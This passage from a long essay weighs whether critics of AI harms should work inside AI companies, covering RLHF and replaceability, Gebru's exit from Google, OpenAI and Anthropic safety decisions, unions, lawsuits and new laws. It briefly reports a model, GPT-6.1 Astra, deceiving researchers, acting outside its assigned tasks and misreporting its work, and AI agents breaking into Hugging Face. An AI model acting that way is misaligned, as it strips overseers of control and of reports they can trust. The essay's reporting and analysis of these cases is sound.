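With T = 2, v = 3 and l = 2, arriving early is worth 2 units. A harm critic who thinks l is 4 would value the same two years at −2. The early start was also worth less than Christiano had hoped, because most of the follow-up research he had planned had to wait for larger models.

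His point about how the work was done is more promising, because the choice of method could increase the good without increasing the harm. He thought it useful to steer companies towards a clean and flexible method, since some of the cruder fixes they might have used don't let engineers change what they reward. With RLHF, engineers could in principle reward a model for treating speakers of two dialects alike. But they could also reward it for whatever keeps customers subscribed, so a critic who distrusts the company may not count the flexibility as a gain.

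### Who else would have built RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about ChatGPT's effect on investment, also doubted that RLHF had been bound to happen. He said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also complained that the claim of inevitability was inconsistent with what people who worked on RLHF had told him earlier, which was that their work made a difference and might well not happen without them.

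Christiano's evidence was the group that built ChatGPT, which he believed was John Schulman's team. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed, and Christiano was confident that he would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling chatbots. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that had no connection with Christiano. That would be better evidence, but it is hard to find in a small field where people change employers. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left OpenAI's RLHF work for DeepMind.

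Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models. Christiano took over when Irving left, and Jan Leike took over when Christiano left. OpenAI filled the post twice, which suggests that q is high for individual posts. But all three men were alignment researchers, so the company didn't have to fall back on someone careless. When plenty of careful people want a job, one refusal changes very little in either direction.

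A sequence of three leaders on one early team is weak evidence about hiring in general. Christiano may also have been harder to replace than that sequence suggests. His wild guess was that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten.

In the same discussion, Christiano conceded that people are likely to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because those who worry least are the ones who take it on. The second reason supports the claim that a careful person's replacement will be less careful. It also casts doubt on the figures that applicants choose for their own V and L, which is why he thought outside oversight was reasonable.

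### Aaronson's year at OpenAI

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalls that friends who feared advanced AI asked him how he could defend OpenAI's existence when it had drawn Google into a race. He answered that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer, through watermarking and other methods, and asked whether they would rather he didn't do it. They told him to carry on, but wanted to know why he didn't seem sadder about it.

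Even people who thought OpenAI had endangered the world wanted Aaronson to work there. A harm critic might have told him to leave, arguing that a respected professor makes the company look responsible. Replaceability would do little to settle that disagreement. OpenAI had approached Aaronson because its staff read his blog, and he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had wondered why they wanted a quantum computing theorist. A company that creates a one-year post for a particular person may not fill it if he declines. If q is low, most of the good and harm that result from his work are attributable to him.

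How much good the professor's work does also depends on what the company does with it. Aaronson told Filan that any safety measure is only as good as the developer's willingness to use it. A watermark that the company never deploys prevents no harm, but the professor's name may still reassure people.

He did appeal to replaceability when Filan asked at what point a company should stop publishing its research. He said that Facebook, Google, the Chinese government or somebody else will do whatever OpenAI doesn't. His example was DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which came with an elaborate system for refusing to draw pornography, violence or the Prophet Muhammad. By his account, another developer released Stable Diffusion, which lacked those limits, within two or three months.

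The example supports the claim that restraint by one company doesn't last, but it also weakens the case for safety work inside that company. People who wanted the forbidden pictures could soon get them elsewhere, so OpenAI's restrictions prevented less harm than a count of DALL·E's refusals would suggest. Aaronson asked what the point of his own work was if anyone could train a model without it. He hoped that the cost of training, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars and rising, would leave the best models with a few companies. If there were only three, he would only have to persuade three to adopt watermarks. He called this a temporary solution, since by 2027 developers three or four years behind would have models as good as those of 2023 or 2024.

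If he was right about the cost, "someone will do it" also becomes a weaker excuse. Experts who refuse to work for any of three companies can't stop all three from hiring other people, but those companies have fewer rivals that would do whatever they leave undone.

### When a refusal changes the outcome

The replaceability argument depends on the company finding someone similar, which it may not be able to do for rare skills. Many engineers can tune a reward model, but far fewer people know enough about African American English to recognise when a model is treating its speakers unfairly. If the company can't hire one of them, it may leave that work undone, so a linguist with this knowledge would add much more than a typical applicant. If she is also a famous critic of the industry, she would lend the company more credibility than her replacement could. Both brackets in the formula are then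 large, and the argument that someone else will do the work doesn't settle whether she should join.

A refusal can also influence other people. Glover thought that a scientist who takes a weapons job makes such research slightly more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion. One who declines on principle slightly improves the moral climate and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job, the applicants he beat will probably complain about the shortage of jobs rather than campaign.

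Williams gave this sort of effect almost no weight in George's case, because George isn't a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Glover largely agreed about obscure scientists but thought someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make a real difference. Emily Bender's answer to Amazon's recruiter became public, unlike George's refusal, but that isn't evidence that anyone followed her example.

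If enough people did follow such examples, they could lead still more people to do the same. Glover called this a spiral and compared it to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying lowers confidence and discourages others. But he admitted that we usually can't tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will go.

Refusals can matter together even when each one seems pointless. Suppose a company needs 20 specialists, and 30 qualified people are initially willing to work for it. If ten of them then refuse, the company can still fill every post. An eleventh refusal leaves a vacancy, but only because the first ten people also refused.

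The result also depends on who refuses. Say that 12 of the 30 are careful. If the company hires without considering how careful people are, about 8 of its 20 specialists will be careful. If all 12 refuse, it hires the remaining 18, which leaves it only two specialists short but with no careful ones. A boycott that attracts only careful people can therefore make the product worse while barely slowing the company down.

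The company can also pay more. Raising 20 salaries from $300,000 to $400,000 would cost $2 million a year, a small sum for a company that spends billions. Higher pay might attract people from outside the original 30 and fill the last two posts. The boycott would still have cost the company money and perhaps delayed it by a few months, which could matter more to a small company.

Critics sometimes respond by asking what would happen if *everyone* refused. Glover didn't think this question helped. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons's argument that the act has to be described in full. George is refusing weapons work when an equally qualified person will accept it, and if everyone in exactly that position refused, the laboratory would still find its staff. Glover warned that ignoring how others will really behave can be dangerous. A country that disarms because the world would be better if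 every country did may be the only one to disarm.

A boycott therefore needs an actual agreement, ideally one that includes the likely replacements. A union or professional association can lower q in a way that people refusing separately can't. Once an agreement exists, fairness also matters. Glover discussed people pushing a car uphill, where anyone who stops pushing makes it harder for the rest. Someone who takes a post that her colleagues have agreed to refuse likewise makes their refusal less effective, and they can reasonably resent it.

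Two earlier cases show that the effect of a refusal depends heavily on whether the company can find someone else to do the work. After Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in 2022, OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November, with a filter built from labels the workers had already supplied. At the Norwegian metalworks, the union did stop the new production system. Managers wanted to install it in that plant, for the workers there, so they had nobody else to turn to. An AI company, however, can look for labellers in another country or have a model do the rating.

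### Refusing whatever the outcome

None of this would satisfy Williams, who didn't think George's decision should depend only on who else had applied. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, divides his objection into the claim that utilitarianism makes us responsible for too much, including what other people do, and the claim that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity.

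Williams used "integrity" to mean more than honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes his concern as how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life-projects. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and the older chemist is asking him to set it aside because a stranger is keen on such weapons.

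Williams's second example makes refusal much harder to defend. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Williams allowed that Jim might be right to shoot, but denied that this was obvious.

Glover thought that refusing in such a case meant keeping your own hands clean while others suffered for it. He named this attitude after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might rule the world, but not with his help. Glover objected that it treats doing harm as worse than knowingly letting it happen, a distinction he distrusted. He also thought we confuse whether a person is admirable with whether their decision is correct. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might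 see a good trait taken too far. But he would sound self-absorbed if he said that he had read Williams and had to protect his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

Glover didn't like absolute rules either. A list of forbidden acts that covered every case would be enormous, and he asked how anyone would decide what belonged on it. It is similarly hard to decide whether working on RLHF belongs on the list, because the method can reduce invented claims in a summary or make a chatbot more persuasive. A critic would need a more general principle, perhaps about exploited labour or stolen work, and that principle would also apply to many other jobs.

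But Glover conceded that Solzhenitsyn's defiance had done more good in Russia than anyone could calculate. He wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A refusal may therefore have good consequences even if the person refusing didn't consider them.

A researcher deciding whether to work on RLHF is much more like George than like Jim. Jim knows exactly who will die if he refuses, while she would be giving up an uncertain improvement to a product that others will also be improving, so far less is lost if she keeps to her principles. If joining is worth only 0.5 units, as in the first example, refusing is reasonable even if she gives very little extra weight to her own part in the harm. She would need to give it much more weight if joining would prevent a large and certain harm. But Williams's argument supports her refusal on the basis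 of her own commitments, and a colleague with different ones could take the same job without losing his integrity. To say that he is wrong to take it, she would have to argue that the company's business is wrongful or that his work there makes things worse.

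## What insiders and outsiders have achieved

Researchers who join AI companies usually hope to change them from within, while those who refuse usually hope that laws, unions or bad publicity will do more. Both approaches now have several years of results. Crediting anyone with a change requires guessing what the company would have done without them, and some of these guesses are more reliable than others.

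### Gebru's two years at Google

Timnit Gebru began as an insider at Google. Two months after she joined, her co-lead Margaret Mitchell was ready to quit, but by late 2020 their team had about a dozen members, including two social scientists they had picked from 300 applicants. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that some senior people in Google's cloud business respected the team and tried to involve it in their work. She also said that Google had watered down some earlier research results after discussions with its publicity and policy staff.

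In November 2020 a senior Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. By Gebru's account, nobody would say who had objected, and she could learn the objections only if her own manager read them to her from a confidential document. She sent six pages of replies and questions. The response was only a request to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. According to Vice, Gebru then offered to remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including openness about the review, and said that otherwise she would negotiate a date for leaving. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she wanted to settle that date after her vacation, but that Google cut off her email before she got back.

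Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave staff a different account in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had given Google one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for the reviewers. In his view, they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and a colleague had consulted and had said she would leave if she didn't get them, so Google accepted her resignation.

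In both accounts, Gebru set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. The accounts differ over whether that amounted to resigning and how much warning Google had. Gebru wrote in her email that she told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they did nothing but ask for updates. A revision could also have addressed Dean's criticisms. Gebru says she asked whether Google wanted her to add or remove a section and never found out. This makes it hard to believe that missing citations were the only reason for the order to withdraw the paper.

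By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. The following February, NDTV reported the changes Google announced after finishing an internal investigation. Google tied executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals, doubled the human-resources staff who work on keeping employees, and promised a clearer process for approving research papers. Dean apologised to staff for his handling of the matter, though not directly to Gebru. He didn't say whether the ethics team would be free to criticise the technology Google sells. Google fired Mitchell the same month.

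These changes came at the end of an investigation into Gebru's departure, so most of the credit for them belongs to the protest over it. Her two years of memos inside the company had achieved much less. In her last email, she told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference." She advised them to seek outside pressure, citing the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had made technology companies start reporting their diversity figures.

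In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues at Google proposed the "model card", a short document that explains what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now publish documents of this kind with their major models. Critics of AI harms working inside a company therefore changed what major AI companies publish, though few people outside the field have heard about it. A company can still leave out embarrassing facts, and regulators might eventually have demanded something similar.

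### Departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its remaining members.

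These insiders didn't get what they had asked for, and their resignations didn't bring the team back. A smaller demand succeeded within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, had refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements.

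Kokotajlo and the journalists deserve much of the credit, because OpenAI had used the agreements for years and gave them up within days of the story. Kokotajlo knew the terms only because he had worked there, but the company didn't change them until outsiders found out. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. California's SB 53 now gives some legal protection to employees who report catastrophic risks, which is part of what Gebru had asked for in 2020. The letter's influence on the law is harder to judge, since the legislature had other reasons to act.

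### Anthropic's pledge and its pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Such a promise should help insiders, who can cite it when managers want to hurry. But a rewritten policy dropped it in February 2026, and Anthropic no longer committed to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Neither the people who had wanted the promise nor anyone outside the company could enforce it.

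In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract run out and promised not to develop AI for weapons, and the staff could fairly claim credit for both. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles.

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026, nine months after giving up its pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It planned to use the extra six weeks to put more technical staff on safety and better protect its models against theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI can help with research on future models. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a precaution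 rather than a response to a particular danger.

Amodei still opposes a full stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The essay in which he announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also defends working in the industry more generally. He recalls asking himself years ago whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, and that these matter a great deal when many groups can build it. This is the replaceability argument again, and it holds only if the careful builder is more careful than the others and doesn't make them hurry.

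It's hard to say who caused Anthropic's pause. The company's safety staff may have asked for it, but a series of break-ins by AI agents had also made the industry look reckless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company once counted as its closest allies. A company roadmap from 19 October had also already called for a policy framework on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

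Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its shares rose on the news. Amodei complained of "costly delays", but investors apparently didn't expect this one to hurt the company much. One day's share price is weak evidence, but if investors do turn out to reward caution, an ordinary manager might choose a delay without idealists on the staff having to argue for it. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes, as it ended the pledge.

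### The model OpenAI didn't release

The clearest recent case of internal safety work stopping a product is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the *New York Times* for a similar account. KTVU says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

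OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it had cancelled the launch of GPT‑6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, as quoted in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*.

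The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came 50 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile paused training of its most capable systems and restarted it after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new model for customers' "hardest projects". So the testers secured a delay of several weeks and perhaps a better-behaved model.

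The company's safety researchers probably deserve a good deal of credit, because nobody outside the company could have seen the faults in an unreleased model. But the company had other reasons to hold the model back. After the intrusion into Hugging Face and later incidents, another escape would have been very damaging, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Business customers also don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A company without safety researchers might have held that model back too, if its ordinary product testers had noticed the faults.

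The Citizen also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the cancelled model launched simulated cyberattacks more often than its predecessors, but this result appears to concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September. If so, people inside the company stopped one model because of its behavior, while outside testers published worrying results about another that was already available to customers.

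None of these decisions improved labellers' pay or gave writers control over their work. That isn't surprising, since the people who made the decisions were worried about losing control of AI. A harm critic can therefore accept all of this evidence and still think insiders have done little about the harms she cares about.

### The employees' letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to help control the pace of automated AI development. By the end of November, Amodei had published two essays whose title resembled theirs, and he was asking for laws requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company.

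The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to say this, since a chief executive risks less when his own staff have already spoken. But OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion that same month, and Amodei had other reasons for changing his mind. The government has done less than the signatories hoped. Anthropic and several competitors signed an agreement with President Trump in September, but it relies on the companies to police themselves.

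### Unions and courts

In May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They had worked for outsourcing firms whose clients included Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Gebru sees the union as a way to limit harmful AI as well as raise pay. She cites Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon driver who wrote the *Noema* essay with her. Williams argues that companies would develop fewer harmful systems if they had less labour to exploit, because those systems would no longer be profitable.

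The hope that higher wages would make ChatGPT unprofitable seems too optimistic, because paying Sama's workers more would have cost OpenAI far too little. A strike at a critical moment could do more, provided OpenAI couldn't quickly find labellers elsewhere. The workers have had more success in court. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that dismissed moderators could sue Meta there, rejecting the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it. The moderators and their lawyers won the right to a trial, but not better pay.

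Hollywood writers had a stronger position because the studios needed them, and their union covered most of the people who could have replaced them. Their 2023 strike ended in a contract under which studios can't make them use AI and must tell them when material they receive is machine-written. The studios probably wouldn't have offered these terms without a strike, so the writers deserve nearly all the credit. However, the contract limits only how one industry uses AI, and AI companies never signed it.

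Lawsuits can affect the training text, which RLHF can't. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was lawful "fair use", but that downloading millions of them from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library was not. Three months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

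The authors' lawsuit got them money that no Anthropic employee had got for them, but it also produced a ruling that companies may train on books they have bought, whether or not the writers agree. The $1.5 billion payment was less than 2% of the $81 billion that, according to KTVU, Anthropic later raised by selling shares. Critics can call this a victory if they wanted compensation, but not if they wanted writers to be able to refuse such training.

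### Laws with penalties

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion.

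That is close to what Anthropic paid the authors, but the Commission can act again if the company breaks the rules again. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy. Those with the most powerful models must also assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The harm critics' 2023 statement asked for disclosure of training data, so outsiders got part of what they wanted, though a summary may be too vague for a writer to tell whether a company used her book.

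Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, introduces outside audits of AI developers. California and New York had mostly required developers to publish their safety plans. Audits are generally more useful to outsiders than plans because an auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did.

Neither law has been in force long enough to judge by its effects. Lawmakers, civil-society groups, AI safety organisations and some of the companies all influenced the rules, so the credit is widely shared. Unlike Anthropic's pledge, the laws can't be cancelled by a chief executive, but legislatures can repeal them, and the companies have plenty of money for lobbying.

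### Successes that nobody sees

Public cases give a distorted picture of inside work. Suppose safety staff raise 100 serious objections. Thirty persuade the company, 60 fail without anyone hearing about them, and ten fail and end in public resignations. The real success rate is 30%. If outsiders hear about all ten resignations but only two of the successes, they will put it at

2 / (2 + 10) = 17%.

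A company that advertises its caution can skew outsiders' estimates in the other direction. If it publicises 20 of the successes, outsiders who also see ten failures will estimate a success rate of 67%. GPT-6.1 Astra is in the public record because OpenAI had to explain away a planned release. An engineer who talked a colleague out of a bad idea over lunch has no evidence of it, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from describing it.

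The harms that outside work prevents are also hard to observe. A law that deters companies from misconduct produces no court cases, and if a company decides not to sell a screening program, nobody can identify the applicants it would have rejected. Critics may also have stopped projects early through just the fear of bad publicity among managers.

The witnesses aren't neutral either, since people who stay at a company have reason to believe they make a difference, and people who left over a dispute have reason to believe nobody could. Better records would help more than further testimony. A company could publish how often its safety staff asked for a delay, how often they got one, and how long it lasted, without revealing technical secrets. Regulators could publish the changes developers made after an inspection.

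### Between joining and refusing

Independent audits let critics examine a company's models without joining its staff. Some audits don't need the company's permission. Chehbouni and colleagues could study Anthropic's training data because the company had released it, and Hofmann and colleagues tested for dialect prejudice in models that anyone could use. Other harms are visible only in unreleased models, internal records or labelling contracts, so auditors need the company to give them access. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from the companies.

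Evaluators can also work inside a company while employed by someone else. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators can see a model before its release, as the people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra did, and the company can't threaten their careers so easily. But they need the right to publish. Without it, an evaluator who finds something alarming is in much the same position as Gebru in November 2020, when managers decided in private whether anyone else could read her work.

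METR, an outside organisation, used its access to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion and corrected early guesses about what the agents were trying to do. But such evaluators usually look for dangerous abilities. To satisfy critics of language-model harms, a company would also have to give access to people who study discrimination and labour.

Researchers can avoid the companies by working on non-commercial models. In 2022, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, a model that could write in 46 natural languages. They trained it on a French public supercomputer. Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had both worked on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, took part. Their work is good evidence that a person can criticise large language models and still help to build one under different rules. Such projects have far less money than the companies, so their findings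 may not hold for the newest commercial systems. Companies can also use published methods for free, which will bother anyone who refuses to help them grow.

The remaining option is to help a company only on stated conditions. Gebru set conditions during a dispute, when Google had already decided what it wanted and could let her go. An expert has more power before she signs a contract and the company can use her name. She could ask for the right to publish without approval, access to the people who label the data, and a date by which the company will adopt her recommendation or explain in public why it hasn't. Such a deadline would suit someone designing a watermark, which does no good if the company never switches it on.

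The company also has to face consequences if it breaks a researcher's conditions. A right to resign adds little, because she already has it. A contract that lets her publish her findings if the company misses the deadline is better. Few researchers are famous enough to get such terms alone, so a professional association or a university might have to negotiate for everyone. If the company refuses, she learns something about how much influence she would have had.

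### What cooperation would cost each side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways AI safety and AI ethics researchers deal with each other. They can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, work side by side without discussing their differences, or look for problems both want to solve while being open about what still divides them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, which they call "critical bridging".

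Researchers looking for problems shared by the two fields collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. One of them read each title and abstract and assigned it up to three kinds of risk and remedy. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, weak regulation and undisclosed training data. Their methods differ more than their concerns. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method ethics researchers hadn't adopted.

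Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the most striking overlap in research on how to learn people's values and preferences, which includes RLHF. RLHF is therefore a natural subject for a joint project. Ethics researchers could work with speakers of African American English to decide what fair treatment would look like, and safety researchers could test whether a model trained on those judgements had really changed or had only learned to pass the tests. A critic who won't improve commercial chatbots could do this work on a non-commercial model.

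Safety and ethics papers have also become more alike in wording, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This may reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools could be making all papers sound the same. They also left out disputes about funding, political philosophy and the nature of AI, which are the ones that matter most to people like Bender and Gebru. They accept that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would only shield a company from criticism.

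A bolder proposal is for the two camps to campaign together politically against the power of the largest AI companies. Supporters argue that the camps needn't agree on whether a language model is a parrot or nearly a superintelligence, because either way a few companies are imposing risks on everybody else without their consent. Both camps could therefore support copyright lawsuits, liability for harmful outputs, competition law and limits on the computing power used for training. They would continue their own research and disagree publicly about the rest.

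One objection to an alliance is that its members start to censor themselves. A safety researcher might stop mentioning extinction because her partners find it embarrassing, and a critic might go easy on a foundation that funds the campaign. Another is that, if no dangerous superintelligence is coming, the benefits of AI may outweigh its harms once companies pay their workers and compensate writers. Someone who believes this would want the harms repaired but would have no reason to oppose further research.

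Safety researchers would probably have to give up some of their ties to the companies, including jobs, money and early access to models. Many would also have to stop treating a small group of careful developers as the safest arrangement, since the campaign would target those developers. Harm critics could still doubt that AI threatens extinction, but they would have to stop ridiculing people who believe it does, and to share a platform with some whose ideas about the far future they find repugnant. That might be too much for Bender and Hanna, who regard much of the talk about AI safety as a con.

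The two sides have sometimes worked separately for the same result. While the European Union was drafting its AI law, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, pressed for the law to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023, a few weeks after condemning that letter, Gebru joined Hanna and the AI Now Institute in asking for the same thing. The final law covered general-purpose models.
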